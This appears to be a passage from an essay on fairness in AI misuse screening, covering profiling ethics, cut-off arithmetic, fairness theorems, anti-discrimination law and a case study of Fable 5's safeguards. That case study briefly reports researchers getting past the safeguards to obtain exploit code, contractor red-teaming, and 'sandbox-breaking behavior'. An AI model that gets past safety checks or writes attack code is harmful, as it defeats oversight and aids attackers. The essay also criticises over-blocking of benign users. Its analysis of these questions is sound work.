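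Lever also argues that background injustice makes further harms harder to justify. In an example she borrows from the philosopher Sally Haslanger, a hospital short of sterile gloves should give special consideration to patients with weak immune systems, because a minor infection could kill them. It would be strange to ignore their vulnerability just because the gloves didn't cause it. Similarly, a police stop is harder to bear for someone who already suffers from racism. Lever concludes that profiling cannot be a normal part of policing, though exceptional circumstances might allow it. According to Lever, Risse has conceded that he and Zeckhauser may have underestimated the incremental harm.

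For a series of checks, Lever's approach works better. If the defender repairs only the guard model for group B, cutting its false-positive rate there from 3% to 1%, the share of B wrongly blocked at least once falls from 10.2% to 8.3%. The team behind the guard model could call that a small gain and leave the model as it is, and the other two teams could reason similarly. If each team considers only the harm its own check adds, no team takes responsibility for the total.

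Risse and Zeckhauser's defence does not cover most of the gaps between groups A and B. In the hypothetical service, misuse is equally common in both groups, so the extra blocks in B do not meet their first assumption. These blocks would also count as disproportionate, because they do not help to catch anyone.

The network filter that treats a "high-risk area" as suspect is closer to real profiling. To use the defence, its operator would need evidence that misuse is more common there and that no other measure works as well at the same cost. Williams (2010), in *Risse and Zeckhauser on Racial Profiling*, doubts that even this would be enough. He imagines that platinum blondes have a higher rate of a serious sexually transmitted disease, and argues that health officials would still not be justified in profiling them.

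Profiling can also fail as a security measure. Risse and Zeckhauser point out that police who search only the likeliest group give everyone else a "free crime", and that terrorists can recruit from groups that attract no attention. During the search for the Washington sniper in 2002, police expected a white man working alone. The two Black men responsible are believed to have passed through roadblocks with incriminating evidence in their car. Someone misusing an AI system can disguise their location even more easily, by renting a server in another country, while an honest resident of the "high-risk area" has no reason to do so.

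### Burdens that build on earlier injustice

*Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (Hellman, 2020) gives a more exact version of the idea that past injustice affects how people should treat its victims today. An actor compounds an injustice if it takes the injustice, or its direct effects, as a reason for doing something that makes the harm worse. Hellman's main example is a woman who is more likely to die in the coming year because her partner has abused her. A life insurer that charges her more has priced the risk correctly, but it makes the abuse cost her money as well.

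Hellman holds that this gives the insurer a weighty moral reason not to charge more, though stronger reasons can override it. For example, someone with an abusive partner may leave even if the partner was once a victim too. Hellman accepts that in hiring and lending the principle may decide only close cases. If only one company follows it, that company may lose customers to less scrupulous competitors, so the law may have to require it of all of them.

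Injustice can make data inaccurate, as when prejudice leads annotators to mistake a dialect for abuse. Better data would then help both the defender and the user. In other cases the data are accurate, but injustice produced the facts they describe. More accurate screening would not help the applicant in Hellman's example, whose skills are weak because she went to an underfunded school.

Internet addresses shared by many users are a difficult case. The data may be accurate, since some misuse does come from these addresses, but so many people share them because the early division of addresses favoured North America and Europe. It is debatable whether that was an injustice or bad luck. Hellman is more confident that people should avoid compounding injustice, but does not reject the idea that they should also avoid compounding misfortune. A defender can act on good evidence of the cause without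 proof, though weaker evidence gives it a weaker reason to act.

Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, agrees that an accurate screen can be objectionable, but because of its future effects rather than the history behind it. He argues that inequality is especially damaging when it follows race, gender or another socially important identity, partly because people who expect rejection adapt to it, often in ways that seem to confirm the stereotype. Similarly, users in a region might turn to VPNs and resellers because misuse screens keep blocking their ordinary access, which would make their traffic look more suspicious.

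The two views will often lead to the same recommendation, but they differ about a person whose account a criminal takes over and uses for fraud. If the platform then bans her because of the fraud, it adds to a wrong she has already suffered, so Hellman's principle gives it a reason to take extra care. Eidelson's argument gives it little reason to do so unless such bans follow a wider social pattern. The views also differ about crowded addresses. If nobody acted unjustly when they divided up the addresses, Hellman's principle gives little reason for extra care toward regions that came online late, but on Eidelson's view the harm to those regions still counts if it deepens a wider social pattern.

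*Evidence Without Injustice* (Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti, 2025) proposes a further test of whether the value of the evidence itself depends on structural injustice. A request for help making nerve gas would presumably be a warning sign in a just society too, but lacking a standard identity card might not be, if the people without one are mostly those their own state has neglected.

### When blocked users are also the victims

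Loosening a screen to spare people it wrongly blocks may hurt other members of their group. A fraudster who writes in Bengali will mostly reach Bengali speakers, and incitement against a minority does most harm to that minority. Risse and Zeckhauser make this argument about crime, noting that most crimes by Black Americans have Black victims and that police racism in the past often meant ignoring those crimes. They add that people hurt by profiling are easy to identify, while those it protects show up only in statistics. The same is true of misuse screening, since users who lose their accounts complain but people don't know when a screen has saved them from a scam.

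Risse and Zeckhauser make this argument as part of their answer to the charge that profiling is an unfair burden. Societies often burden people unequally for a public good. A new runway brings noise only to its neighbours, and a military draft may fall only on young men. They think such burdens are fair where people have chosen them democratically and accept that unequal burdens benefit society overall. Where people don't accept this, the more heavily burdened group must gain on balance from that good or be compensated. AI companies set their screens without a vote of their users, so the more demanding standard fits them.

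In the hypothetical service, the defender could lower B's false-positive rate to A's by raising the cut-off for B alone. Whether this would help B depends on how much a block and an act of misuse each harm its members. If scores follow the bell curves described earlier, recall in B would fall from 90% to 81%. About 999 fewer legitimate users would be blocked, and nine more of B's 100 misusers would get through. If each of those nine defrauded five members of B, 45 people would lose money. Members of B would probably accept that exchange if a block meant a closed account and the frauds were small, but would probably refuse it if a block meant retyping a request and each fraud cost a year's savings.

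Risse and Zeckhauser acknowledge that a gain for the group is not a gain for each member. Randolph did not plausibly benefit from being stopped fifty times. They think the police may ask people like him to bear this burden only when the need is urgent, and they suggest devices to show officers that police have already checked a car. A trusted user who keeps triggering the same classifier has a similar claim to some lasting record of having passed earlier checks.

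The argument also fails for some groups. Risse and Zeckhauser doubt that it justifies extra screening of Arabs at airports, because Arabs do not benefit disproportionately from the added security. It is similarly weak for screening against biological weapons, which threaten people everywhere, and for a rate limit that blocks someone who shares an IP address with many others from a shop on another continent. In these cases, people bear an extra burden for a benefit that others share equally or that only others receive. Compensation, such as a refund for lost days, might be fairer, though Risse and Zeckhauser note that people may find payment insulting.

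Even when a group benefits, its members may not want to be protected this way. Risse and Zeckhauser accept that Black Americans have good reason to oppose profiling by institutions that have mistreated them. To avoid relying on paternalism, Risse and Zeckhauser call for democratic endorsement by the affected communities, less police abuse and a sustained dialogue. Likewise, a company that claims to block Bengali speakers for their own protection should be able to show that it has asked some of them whether they want it.

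Lever draws a different conclusion from the same facts about victims. If Black people are more likely to suffer violent crime, she argues, the police should focus on them as potential victims instead of potential criminals. For an online platform, that could mean providing moderators who understand the language and a way to report scams in it.

The interests of victims and wrongly blocked users conflict when a defender moves the cut-off of a given screen, because fewer wrongful blocks then mean more missed misuse. But a screen that handles a language poorly can fail both groups at once, as Sabadin and colleagues found with the guard model PolyGuard in Arabic, and a better Arabic classifier would help both. Until one exists, the defender still has to choose a cut-off. If the misuse is grave and the blocks are brief, Arabic speakers may reasonably want the stricter screen.

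## Setting the cut-off: a worked comparison of rules

Suppose the defender of the hypothetical service considers a stricter cut-off. It would raise recall from 90% to 95% in both groups, but the false-positive rate would rise from 0.5% to 1% in group A and from 1.5% to 4% in group B.

| | First cut-off | Stricter cut-off | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misusers caught in A | 810 | 855 | +45 |
| Misusers caught in B | 90 | 95 | +5 |
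| Wrongly blocked in A | 4,495 | 8,991 | +4,496 |
| Wrongly blocked in B | 1,499 | 3,996 | +2,497 |
| Precision in A | 15% | 8.7% | |
| Precision in B | 6% | 2.3% | |

The change catches 50 more misusers and wrongly blocks about 6,993 more people. Members of B are 10% of users but account for 36% of the extra wrongful blocks. For each additional misuser caught, the service wrongly blocks about 100 more people in A and 500 more in B, or 140 across the service.

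The burden differs because users in B whose scores lie between the old cut-off and the new one are about one-fifth as likely to be misusers as users in A with scores in the same range. Of these newly flagged users, 45 of 4,541 in A are misusers (about 1%), compared with 5 of 2,502 in B (about 0.2%).

### Counting and weighting wrongful blocks

If every wrongful block counts equally, the stricter cut-off is worth adopting when letting one misuser through does more than 140 times the harm of one wrongful block. A defender might decide that fraud that empties bank accounts meets this condition but spam does not.

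A defender may instead give extra weight to blocks in B, for instance because its members are worse off to begin with. If w is that weight, the break-even ratio is

(4,496 + 2,497 × w) ÷ 50

With a weight of three, a missed misuse has to be about 240 times as bad as a wrongful block in A before the stricter cut-off is better. The choice of weight therefore determines which cut-off is better when the ratio is between 140 and 240. For example, if a missed misuse is 200 times as bad, equal counting favours the stricter cut-off, but any weight above about 2.2 favours keeping the first cut-off.

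The defender can also measure the burden in days. If a block lasts one day in A and ten in B, as assumed earlier, the change adds about 29,466 days of lost access, or 589 days for each extra misuser caught. B then bears 85% of the added burden, even though its members get no special weight.

A screen can produce a net benefit overall and still leave one group worse off. Suppose again that a missed misuse is 200 times as bad as a wrongful block, and that misusers harm only members of their own group. Counting each wrongful block as one unit of harm, under the stricter screen A avoids 9,000 units of harm from misuse and suffers 4,496 from wrongful blocks, while B avoids 1,000 and suffers 2,497. The service as a whole benefits but B is worse off, and the same is true at any ratio between 140 and 500. Anyone who defends the stricter screen on the grounds that it protects B's own members should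 do this calculation for B separately.

Scanlon's view compares only the strongest complaint on each side, so none of these ratios matters. If a misuser takes someone's savings and a blocked user loses at most an afternoon, the view supports the stricter cut-off, however many users are blocked. It supports the first cut-off if the misuse is spam and a blocked courier loses a month's income, however much spam gets through.

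### Catastrophic misuse

The weights stop affecting this choice when misuse is harmful enough. If one missed misuse is 10,000 times as bad as a wrongful block, the stricter cut-off is better unless each block in B counts about 198 times as much as one in A. At a ratio of a million, that weight would have to be about 20,000. Everyone who gives priority to the worse off has far smaller weights in mind.

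Even a defender who considers a misuse catastrophic also needs some estimate of how often people attempt it. The figure of 140 assumes one misuser in 1,000 users. With one in 100,000, the same change in error rates would catch an average of 0.5 more misusers and wrongly block about 7,000 more people. To justify the change, a missed misuse would have to be 14,000 times as bad as a wrongful block, or 24,000 times if wrongful blocks in B count triple.

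Weights still have some effect if the defender can put the cut-off anywhere instead of choosing between two. Suppose misuse has its original base rate, a missed misuse is 10,000 times as bad as a wrongful block, and scores follow the bell curves described earlier. The best separate cut-off for B would wrongly block about 14% of its legitimate members if all blocks count equally, and about 8% if blocks in B count triple. Tripling the weight spares thousands of people a wrongful block, but B's false-positive rate is still twice that of the stricter cut-off in the table.

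For catastrophic misuse, then, the main ways left to help B are to shorten the blocks, make them less harmful, or improve the screen's accuracy for B. The high stakes are also a reason to pay for better accuracy, since five of B's misusers still get through at the stricter cut-off.

### Two standards of equality

A defender could require the screen to meet a statistical standard of equality instead of weighing burdens. The best-known dispute about such standards concerns COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined its scores in Broward County, Florida, and compared false-positive rates. Among defendants who were not rearrested, COMPAS had put 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants in the higher-risk category. The company behind COMPAS compared precision instead, and replied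 that a high-risk label was about equally reliable for both races.

Equal false-positive rates and equal precision are both attractive standards. The first means an honest person's chance of being wrongly blocked doesn't depend on their group, and the second means a flag is equally strong evidence against members of either group.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows why COMPAS could not meet both standards without giving something else up. Rearranged, the formula for precision given earlier becomes

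false-positive rate = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × recall

If two groups have the same precision and recall, the last two terms are identical, so the false-positive rate depends only on the base rate. In Broward County, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were rearrested, so with equal precision their error rates had to differ. A perfect screen is the exception because its false-positive rate is zero in every group.

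Suppose that misuse in the hypothetical service were three times as common in B as in A, at 0.3% rather than 0.1%. If the screen caught 90% of misusers in both groups, with equal precision, the formula would give a false-positive rate of 0.5% in A and 1.5% in B. These are the service's actual rates at the first cut-off. A threefold gap can thus arise without any difference in recall or precision. The defender could equalise the false-positive rates and keep precision equal only by cutting recall in B to 30%, which would let 70% of its misusers continue.

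Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores that express a probability of misuse. They consider three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group, which means that among people with a score of 10%, one in ten is a misuser, whichever group they belong to.
- Legitimate users have the same average score in both groups.
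- Misusers have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the scores predict perfectly. A short calculation shows why. Let p be a group's base rate, x the average score of its legitimate users and y the average score of its misusers. If the scores are calibrated, their average over the whole group must equal p, so

p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, and therefore x = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × (1 − y)

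If x and y are the same in both groups, p must be the same too, unless prediction is perfect (x is 0 and y is 1). Kleinberg and colleagues also show that the conflict remains even if the conditions need only hold approximately.

The gap in the hypothetical service exists because the screen is less accurate for B, not because of this conflict, since A and B have the same base rate. Under the bell curves, the defender could raise B's cut-off to match A's false-positive rate of 1%, and recall in B would be about 87%. Matching A's precision of 8.7% would require a false-positive rate of about 0.9% in B, with recall of about 86%. The two standards therefore require almost the same cut-off. Under either, 13 or 14 of B's 100 misusers get through, while the screen misses only 5% of A's. A screen that was more accurate for B could have equal false-positive rates, precision and recall across both groups,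 and the theorems don't rule this out.

### Objections to equal false-positive rates

Several philosophers and statisticians deny that unequal false-positive rates are unfair in themselves. The philosopher Robert Long gives the example of a teacher who grades two sections of a class. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, while Section 2 has 10 that deserve an A and 20 that deserve a B. In both sections, 80% of the Bs the teacher gives are correct. In Section 1 the teacher gives 10 Bs, two of them by mistake, so 10% of the students who deserved an A get a B. In Section 2 the teacher gives 20 Bs, four of them by mistake, so the figure is 40%.

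Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that nobody can complain that a difference in error rates is unfair if it gives them no reason to prefer being in the other group. Long considers a student in Section 2 who complains that he was four times as likely to get the wrong grade as students in the other section. The student has no reason to wish he had been in that section, because the same teacher would have graded the same paper in the same way.

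Equalising false-positive rates can also hurt the group it is meant to help. Long imagines a programme that uses COMPAS to give money to people at high risk of rearrest. To equalise the rates, its managers would have to set a higher cut-off for Black defendants, so some would be denied money that white defendants with the same risk received.

Long thinks the cut-off should instead follow the harm that each kind of error does. If correct decisions cause no harm, and a missed misuse is R times as bad as a wrongful block, the defender should block a user whose probability of misuse is above

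1 ÷ (1 + R)

When R is 200, the probability of misuse required for a block is about 0.5%. The same probability should apply to everyone unless errors harm members of one group more. If a wrongful block does three times as much harm to members of group B, the required probability for them rises to about 1.5%. Long accepts cut-offs that differ between groups for this reason, but not adjustments made only to equalise false-positive rates.

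This rule does not justify the hypothetical service's cut-off. The newly flagged users in A have a 1% chance of being misusers, while those in B have a 0.2% chance. With R at 200, the defender should block the newly flagged users in A but not those in B. Because the service applies the same cut-off score to everyone, it blocks members of B on less evidence of misuse. Long regards that as unfair because the scores are miscalibrated, meaning that the same score corresponds to different probabilities of misuse in different groups. His argument about the two sections also fails here, because an honest member of B does have reason to wish that the screen treated her as a member of A.

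| How many times as bad a missed misuse is | What a single standard of risk recommends |
|---|---|
| Below about 100 | First cut-off for both groups |
| About 100 to 500 | Stricter cut-off for A alone |
| Above about 500 | Stricter cut-off for both groups |

If wrongful blocks harm members of B three times as much, the upper boundary rises from 500 to about 1,500.

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, also recommend treating people of similar risk similarly. They note that a false-positive rate averages over all legitimate members of a group, most of whom are nowhere near the cut-off. Economists call this problem infra-marginality. In their view, fairness depends on whether the people just above the cut-off are equally risky in each group. A defender can apply this by reviewing a sample of users just above the cut-off. If a smaller share of them are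 misusers in B than in A, the screen is too strict on B at the cut-off.

Ignoring group membership can make scores unfair. In Broward County, women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended less than half the time, about as often as men with a score of five. Men with a score of seven reoffended more than 60% of the time. A judge who treated equal scores alike would therefore have been too harsh on women, and Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women to avoid this. The hypothetical screen similarly overstates the risk posed by B's members.

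Calibration is a weak safeguard on its own. A bank that wants to keep out creditworthy Black applicants can judge everyone by neighbourhood and ignore income and credit history. If Black and white residents of each neighbourhood default at the same rate, its scores are perfectly calibrated. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this with redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans to whole districts. A network filter that gives every user in a "high-risk area" the same score has the same weakness. Its scores can be right on average even if the filter ignores evidence that would clear most of the people it blocks.

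A gap in error rates can arise even when a predictor is calibrated and base rates are equal. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, imagines people who each receive a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads. A predictor reads the label and predicts heads if the chance is above one half. Chance then divides the people between two rooms:

| | Room 1 | Room 2 |
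|---|---|---|
| Coins and their chance of heads | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Tails wrongly predicted as heads | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Precision of "heads" | 75% | 60% |

The predictor uses only the right information and does not use room membership, yet it makes more errors in Room 2 because the coins there are harder to predict. Hedden concludes that, of the eleven statistical standards he examines, only calibration could be necessary for fairness. He still thinks that violating the others may be evidence that something is wrong, and suggests that the best remedy may be to change something other than the predictor, such as how people act on its predictions.

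Some critics think this goes too far. A reply to Hedden, summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, argues that his reasoning does not apply to most automated decision systems in use today, so equal error rates may still be necessary for some of them. The chapter *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* instead argues that a lack of calibration need not make an algorithm unfair, since people don't think it makes ordinary hiring unfair. On that view, a defender should be open in principle to correcting unequal false-positive rates after the fact.

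The defender of the hypothetical service doesn't have to settle this dispute, because its screen fails by both standards. The false-positive rates are unequal, and the same score means different things in A and B. The dispute matters more for a service whose scores are calibrated but whose groups have different base rates of misuse. In that case, legitimate members of one group are blocked more often because a larger share of their group misuses the service. Long would still keep a single standard of risk, but he accepts that a high false-positive rate can damage a whole community and that a defender should count that damage as part of the harm of each error.

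### Levelling down

A defender can equalize false-positive rates by lowering B's rate or raising A's. Starting from the stricter cut-off, it could lower A's cut-off further until A's rate also reached 4%. This would wrongly block about 26,973 more people in A and spare nobody in B. Even if the change caught all 45 of A's remaining misusers, it would wrongly block about 600 people for each misuser caught.

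The levelling-down objection described earlier applies to common software as well as imaginary cases. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, ran the standard examples included with two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. The toolkits narrowed the gap between men and women partly by improving results for the worse-off group and partly by worsening them for the other.

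Developers usually ask for the most accurate model that satisfies the equality standard. Reversing a decision reduces accuracy least where the model is least certain, and both groups contain uncertain cases, so the most accurate way to close a gap is to change some decisions in each group. Closing it only by improving results for the worse-off group would mean reversing decisions about which the model is more confident, which would reduce accuracy more.

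The harm is clearest in medicine. Mittelstadt and colleagues imagine a screening system that misses more future lung cancers in Black patients than in white ones. Its developers can flag more of the uncertain Black patients as high risk, which leads to some unnecessary scans but finds more cancers. When they can't improve detection for Black patients any further, they can still close the remaining gap by labelling some white patients low risk. More white patients then miss treatment, without any benefit to Black patients.

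Standard fairness reports often give only the difference between groups, which can hide whether one group's rate fell or the other's rose. If the false-positive rate is 1% for group A and 4% for group B, the gap closes whether B's rate falls to 1% or A's rises to 4%. A defender should therefore publish each group's rate before and after the change.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum level of performance that every group must reach. In misuse screening, the rule could require the screen to let through at least 98.5% of legitimate users in each group (a false-positive rate of at most 1.5%). The first cut-off meets that rule, while the stricter one fails it for group B. Under this rule there is no reason to make A's results worse. The defender still has to choose the level, though, and a strict limit on wrongful blocks may let more misuse through in the group for which the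 screen is less accurate.

The company can repair the screen without first levelling down, which would block 26,973 more people. A political argument for levelling down is that the company would receive far more complaints if the majority suffered B's error rate, and so might repair the screen sooner. But a company that ignores B's complaints is unlikely to adopt this policy voluntarily.

### A stricter cut-off for A alone

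A maximum false-positive rate of 1.5% would allow the defender to use the stricter cut-off for A and keep the first one for B. Applying a single standard of risk gives the same pair of cut-offs when a missed misuse is 100 to 500 times as bad as a wrongful block. The table compares this pair with the alternatives.

| Cut-off | False-positive rate in A and B | Misusers caught | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
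| First one for both | 0.5%, 1.5% | 900 | 5,994 |
| Stricter one for both | 1%, 4% | 950 | 12,987 |
| Stricter one for A alone | 1%, 1.5% | 945 | 10,490 |
| Stricter one for A, with B's rate lowered to match | 1%, 1% | about 942 | 9,990 |
| Stricter one for B, with A's rate raised to match | 4%, 4% | 950 to 995 | 39,960 |

Compared with applying the stricter cut-off to everyone, the split blocks 2,497 fewer legitimate members of B and lets five more misusers through. Members of A might object that the screen blocks them at a score at which it lets members of B through. This objection is weak as long as that score indicates five times the risk in A, and A still has the lower false-positive rate. It would become stronger if better training made the scores equally reliable for both groups and the defender still kept the split.

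The arrangement also assumes that misusers stay in their own group. A misuser who learns that B faces a looser screen has a reason to pose as a member of B. If every misuser did so, the screen would catch 90% of them, or 900, the same number as before the change, while wrongly blocking 4,496 more people in A.

If more than about 29% of A's misusers passed as members of B, the split would cause more wrongful blocks per extra catch than the stricter cut-off for everyone. If half did, the split would catch about 922 misusers and cause about 200 wrongful blocks per extra catch instead of 100.

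Evasion could also harm B. If all 900 of A's misusers passed as members of B, the apparent base rate of misuse in B would rise from 0.1% to about 1%. A defender who trusted its records might conclude that B was a high-risk group and tighten the screen for its real members. The danger depends on how easily outsiders can pass as members and how much they gain by it. Few people may bother for minor misuse, but the defender should assume that determined attackers will try when the misuse would be catastrophic, which makes a split cut-off harder to justify in those cases.

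### The law on separate cut-offs

The US Constitution's equal protection clause restricts government bodies, so courts would strictly examine a public agency's use of different cut-offs for different races, even if the agency meant to help the disadvantaged group. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe limited exceptions, but their main example, race-conscious college admissions, is out of date because the Supreme Court ruled against such programmes in 2023. They also cite a 2016 decision in which Wisconsin's highest court accepted risk tools that differ by sex because these were more accurate. The defendant had not raised an equal protection claim, so the court did not settle that question.

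The clause does not bind private companies directly, but statutes may. In housing and employment, federal law has allowed claims against rules that disadvantage a protected group without good reason, even if nobody intended the effect. These statutes cover only particular fields, so they may apply to a screen that locks couriers out of their work but not to one that downgrades a chatbot's answers.

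A 2024 Colorado law would have gone further, requiring companies to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" in important decisions such as hiring and lending. In April 2026 the AI company xAI sued to stop it, and the federal Justice Department asked to join the case. According to Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Anti-Discrimination Law Is Dead Before It Ever Took Effect* (2026), the department argued that a duty to prevent unequal outcomes forces companies to make decisions based on race and sex, which would violate equal protection.

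That argument directly threatens laws that would require separate cut-offs by race or sex. It applies less clearly to a company that improves a classifier's accuracy on a dialect, since the company can then apply the same rule to everyone. No court has decided the point in this case. Colorado agreed to suspend enforcement and repealed the law in May 2026, before it took effect.

The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) explains that it drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Companies must instead tell people when an automated system materially influences an important decision, explain an unfavourable outcome within 30 days, let people correct wrong personal data and, where commercially reasonable, offer human review. These duties would help some wrongly blocked people, but they don't require a company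 to compare error rates between groups. The law also covers only decisions it defines as consequential, and many misuse blocks may not meet that definition.

Even these duties may go unenforced for a time. National Law Review's *Major Developments Put Colorado’s AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026) reports that the court order also applies to any replacement law. Once the state has adopted its detailed rules, xAI will ask the court to block the law, and the order bars enforcement until 14 days after the court rules on that request. As of late October 2026, the state's rules were not final.

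Mondaq's *Colorado Repeals And Replaces Its AI Act* describes a December 2025 executive order that directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reports that a later federal proposal, in July, still singled out Colorado's repealed law. For a company operating in the United States, setting cut-offs by race or sex therefore carries more legal risk than setting them by language, although language can be closely tied to national origin.

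EU law distinguishes between direct and indirect discrimination. The Race Equality Directive of 2000 covers services offered to the public, and a similar directive of 2004 covers sex discrimination. A separate cut-off for an ethnic group would be direct discrimination, which a company generally cannot justify by citing a good purpose. The 2000 directive lets member states adopt measures that compensate for ethnic disadvantage, but a company would need to check whether national law allows it to take such measures.

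A single cut-off that blocks one ethnic group more often could be indirect discrimination. The cut-off is lawful if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Preventing fraud or weapons work is a legitimate aim, so the dispute would probably be about whether the cut-off is necessary. A defender would find this hard to show if it could have caught the same misusers with fewer wrongful blocks in group B.

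Article 4a of the EU AI Act, its rule on sensitive data, requires a defender to delete data on ethnicity once it has corrected the bias. The rule therefore fits a project to test and retrain the screen much better than a permanent cut-off by ethnicity, which would need those data whenever the screen ran. It also does not solve the problem of direct discrimination. A cut-off by language needs no data on ethnicity, but a court could still examine whether it puts an ethnic group at a disadvantage.

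## Reducing the gap and correcting errors

A defender can prevent wrongful blocks, make them less harmful, or undo them afterwards. Prevention is best because it requires no effort from the people affected, whereas a Bengali speaker who is wrongly blocked has to notice the error and appeal it. A defender should therefore retrain the screen first, then make its response less severe, then offer another way to get access, and rely on appeals for the errors that remain. The defender has to start monitoring wrongful blocks by group before making any of these changes, because without earlier figures nobody can tell whether a change worked.

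### Retraining on the missed dialects and languages

Kim and colleagues nearly closed the gap in an image-prompt filter by retraining it with about 40 machine-written dialect examples, but a defender should expect to need many more and should get them from native speakers. The examples should include harmful requests as well as harmless ones. If they are all harmless, the classifier may learn to associate the dialect with harmless requests, and misusers could then evade it by imitating the dialect.

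The test requests should come from different writers than the training requests. Otherwise the classifier may do well only because it has learned a few people's writing habits. The defender should also train several versions of the classifier before trusting an improvement, since results can vary between training runs.

Falling recall is the main sign that retraining has failed. In the hypothetical service, raising the cut-off for group B would reduce its false-positive rate to 0.5% without retraining, with a recall of 81%. If retraining on new data produces the same two figures, it has achieved no more than raising the cut-off would have. Successful retraining would lower the false-positive rate while keeping recall near 90%.

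Other screens need different fixes. A network filter can detect shared addresses and give them higher limits, and developers can train an identity check to recognise more types of document.

### The case of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with conservatively tuned safeguards. Requests on some topics went to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, and the safeguards caught nearly all biology requests. Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

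Anthropic's tests had shown that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon capabilities they could not find elsewhere. Anthropic argued that such misuse could be catastrophic, and that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. Biology users lost nothing they had before, since they could still use the weaker model. But they bore the burden of an early release that mainly benefited other customers and Anthropic itself, so the company had a particular duty to repair the classifier quickly.

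The broad blocking was deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains the same approach for cybersecurity. The classifiers block clearly harmful requests, ambiguous ones, and a safety margin of probably benign ones. The margin catches some harmful requests that look innocent. It also limits the effect of small jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a safeguard, because a user who gets slightly past the boundary gains access only to probably benign requests. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

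In June, Amazon researchers got past the safeguards and had Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that demonstrated an attack. Anthropic says every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration, so it regarded the bypass as a minor intrusion into the safety margin. The US government restricted the model anyway. Before restoring access on 1 July, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. It acknowledged that the classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging more often.

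In August, Anthropic corrected the biology classifier, which works from a "constitution", a set of written rules for what to allow and what to block. Anthropic rewrote the rules to describe benign uses in detail, asked internal and outside experts to comment, produced new training data from the rules, and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research, meaning research that could serve good or bad ends. Fable 5 could now answer many more questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5.

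Anthropic reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in its testing. If people asked the same questions before and after, roughly 85% of the earlier fallbacks were on requests that Anthropic now considers safe enough to answer. Its September announcement, however, described the figure as a reduction in fallbacks on benign questions about elementary biology and medicine. That description would leave out professional researchers, whose requests the classifier still blocks on purpose.

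The September figure for cybersecurity is also ambiguous. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in one place and about 60% fewer interventions per session for users of its coding tool in another. Part of the reduction came from a policy change that lets Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5 was not allowed to do. The change helps users who make these requests, but it does not make the classifier more accurate. Anthropic still blocks searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, saying that attackers use this technique more often than defenders do.

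The reductions continued in November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with 5.1 in early testing, with 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. If those two subjects accounted for all the blocks, about three-quarters of the blocks under Fable 5.1 were in cybersecurity.

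### What the Fable 5 figures leave out

A defender can always reduce false positives by letting more misuse through, so these figures should be read alongside recall. Anthropic's August announcement gave no recall figures for biology. For cybersecurity, Anthropic published recall for all harmful categories combined, and Fable 5.1's classifiers reached the top of the scale, so the test could not reveal a small decline. Outside testing is more informative. Trajectory Labs, a contractor, spent about 74 hours and over 6,500 requests trying to get working attacks out of Fable 5.1. It got none from that model alone, though in four sessions it obtained one with help from a second, weaker model. These results are good evidence that the safeguards remained hard to beat for people working in that way.

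Anthropic did not break down the reductions by language. Suppose speakers of one language accounted for 7% of biology fallbacks before the August update. If the update cut fallbacks by only 20% for them and by 90% for everyone else, the overall reduction would still be 85%. If the two groups had started with equal rates, speakers of that language would now encounter fallbacks eight times as often as everyone else.

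Anthropic tests for over-refusal in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian, but it reports one combined rate, 0.34% for Fable 5.1 on its consumer site. If the prompts were split equally among the languages and all the errors were in one language, that language's rate would be 2.4%. The test also omits the classifiers that cause the fallbacks.

Users' complaints suggest that the burden fell unevenly across occupations. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief US said that in his company's tests, routine defensive-security terms triggered the fallback far more often than the "roughly 5% false-positive rate" Anthropic had reported. Anthropic's 5% was an upper limit on the share of all sessions that triggered the safeguards, rightly or wrongly. Both accounts could be true, because a profession that accounts for 2% of sessions could trigger the fallback in every session and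 add only two percentage points to the overall share.

### Softening the response

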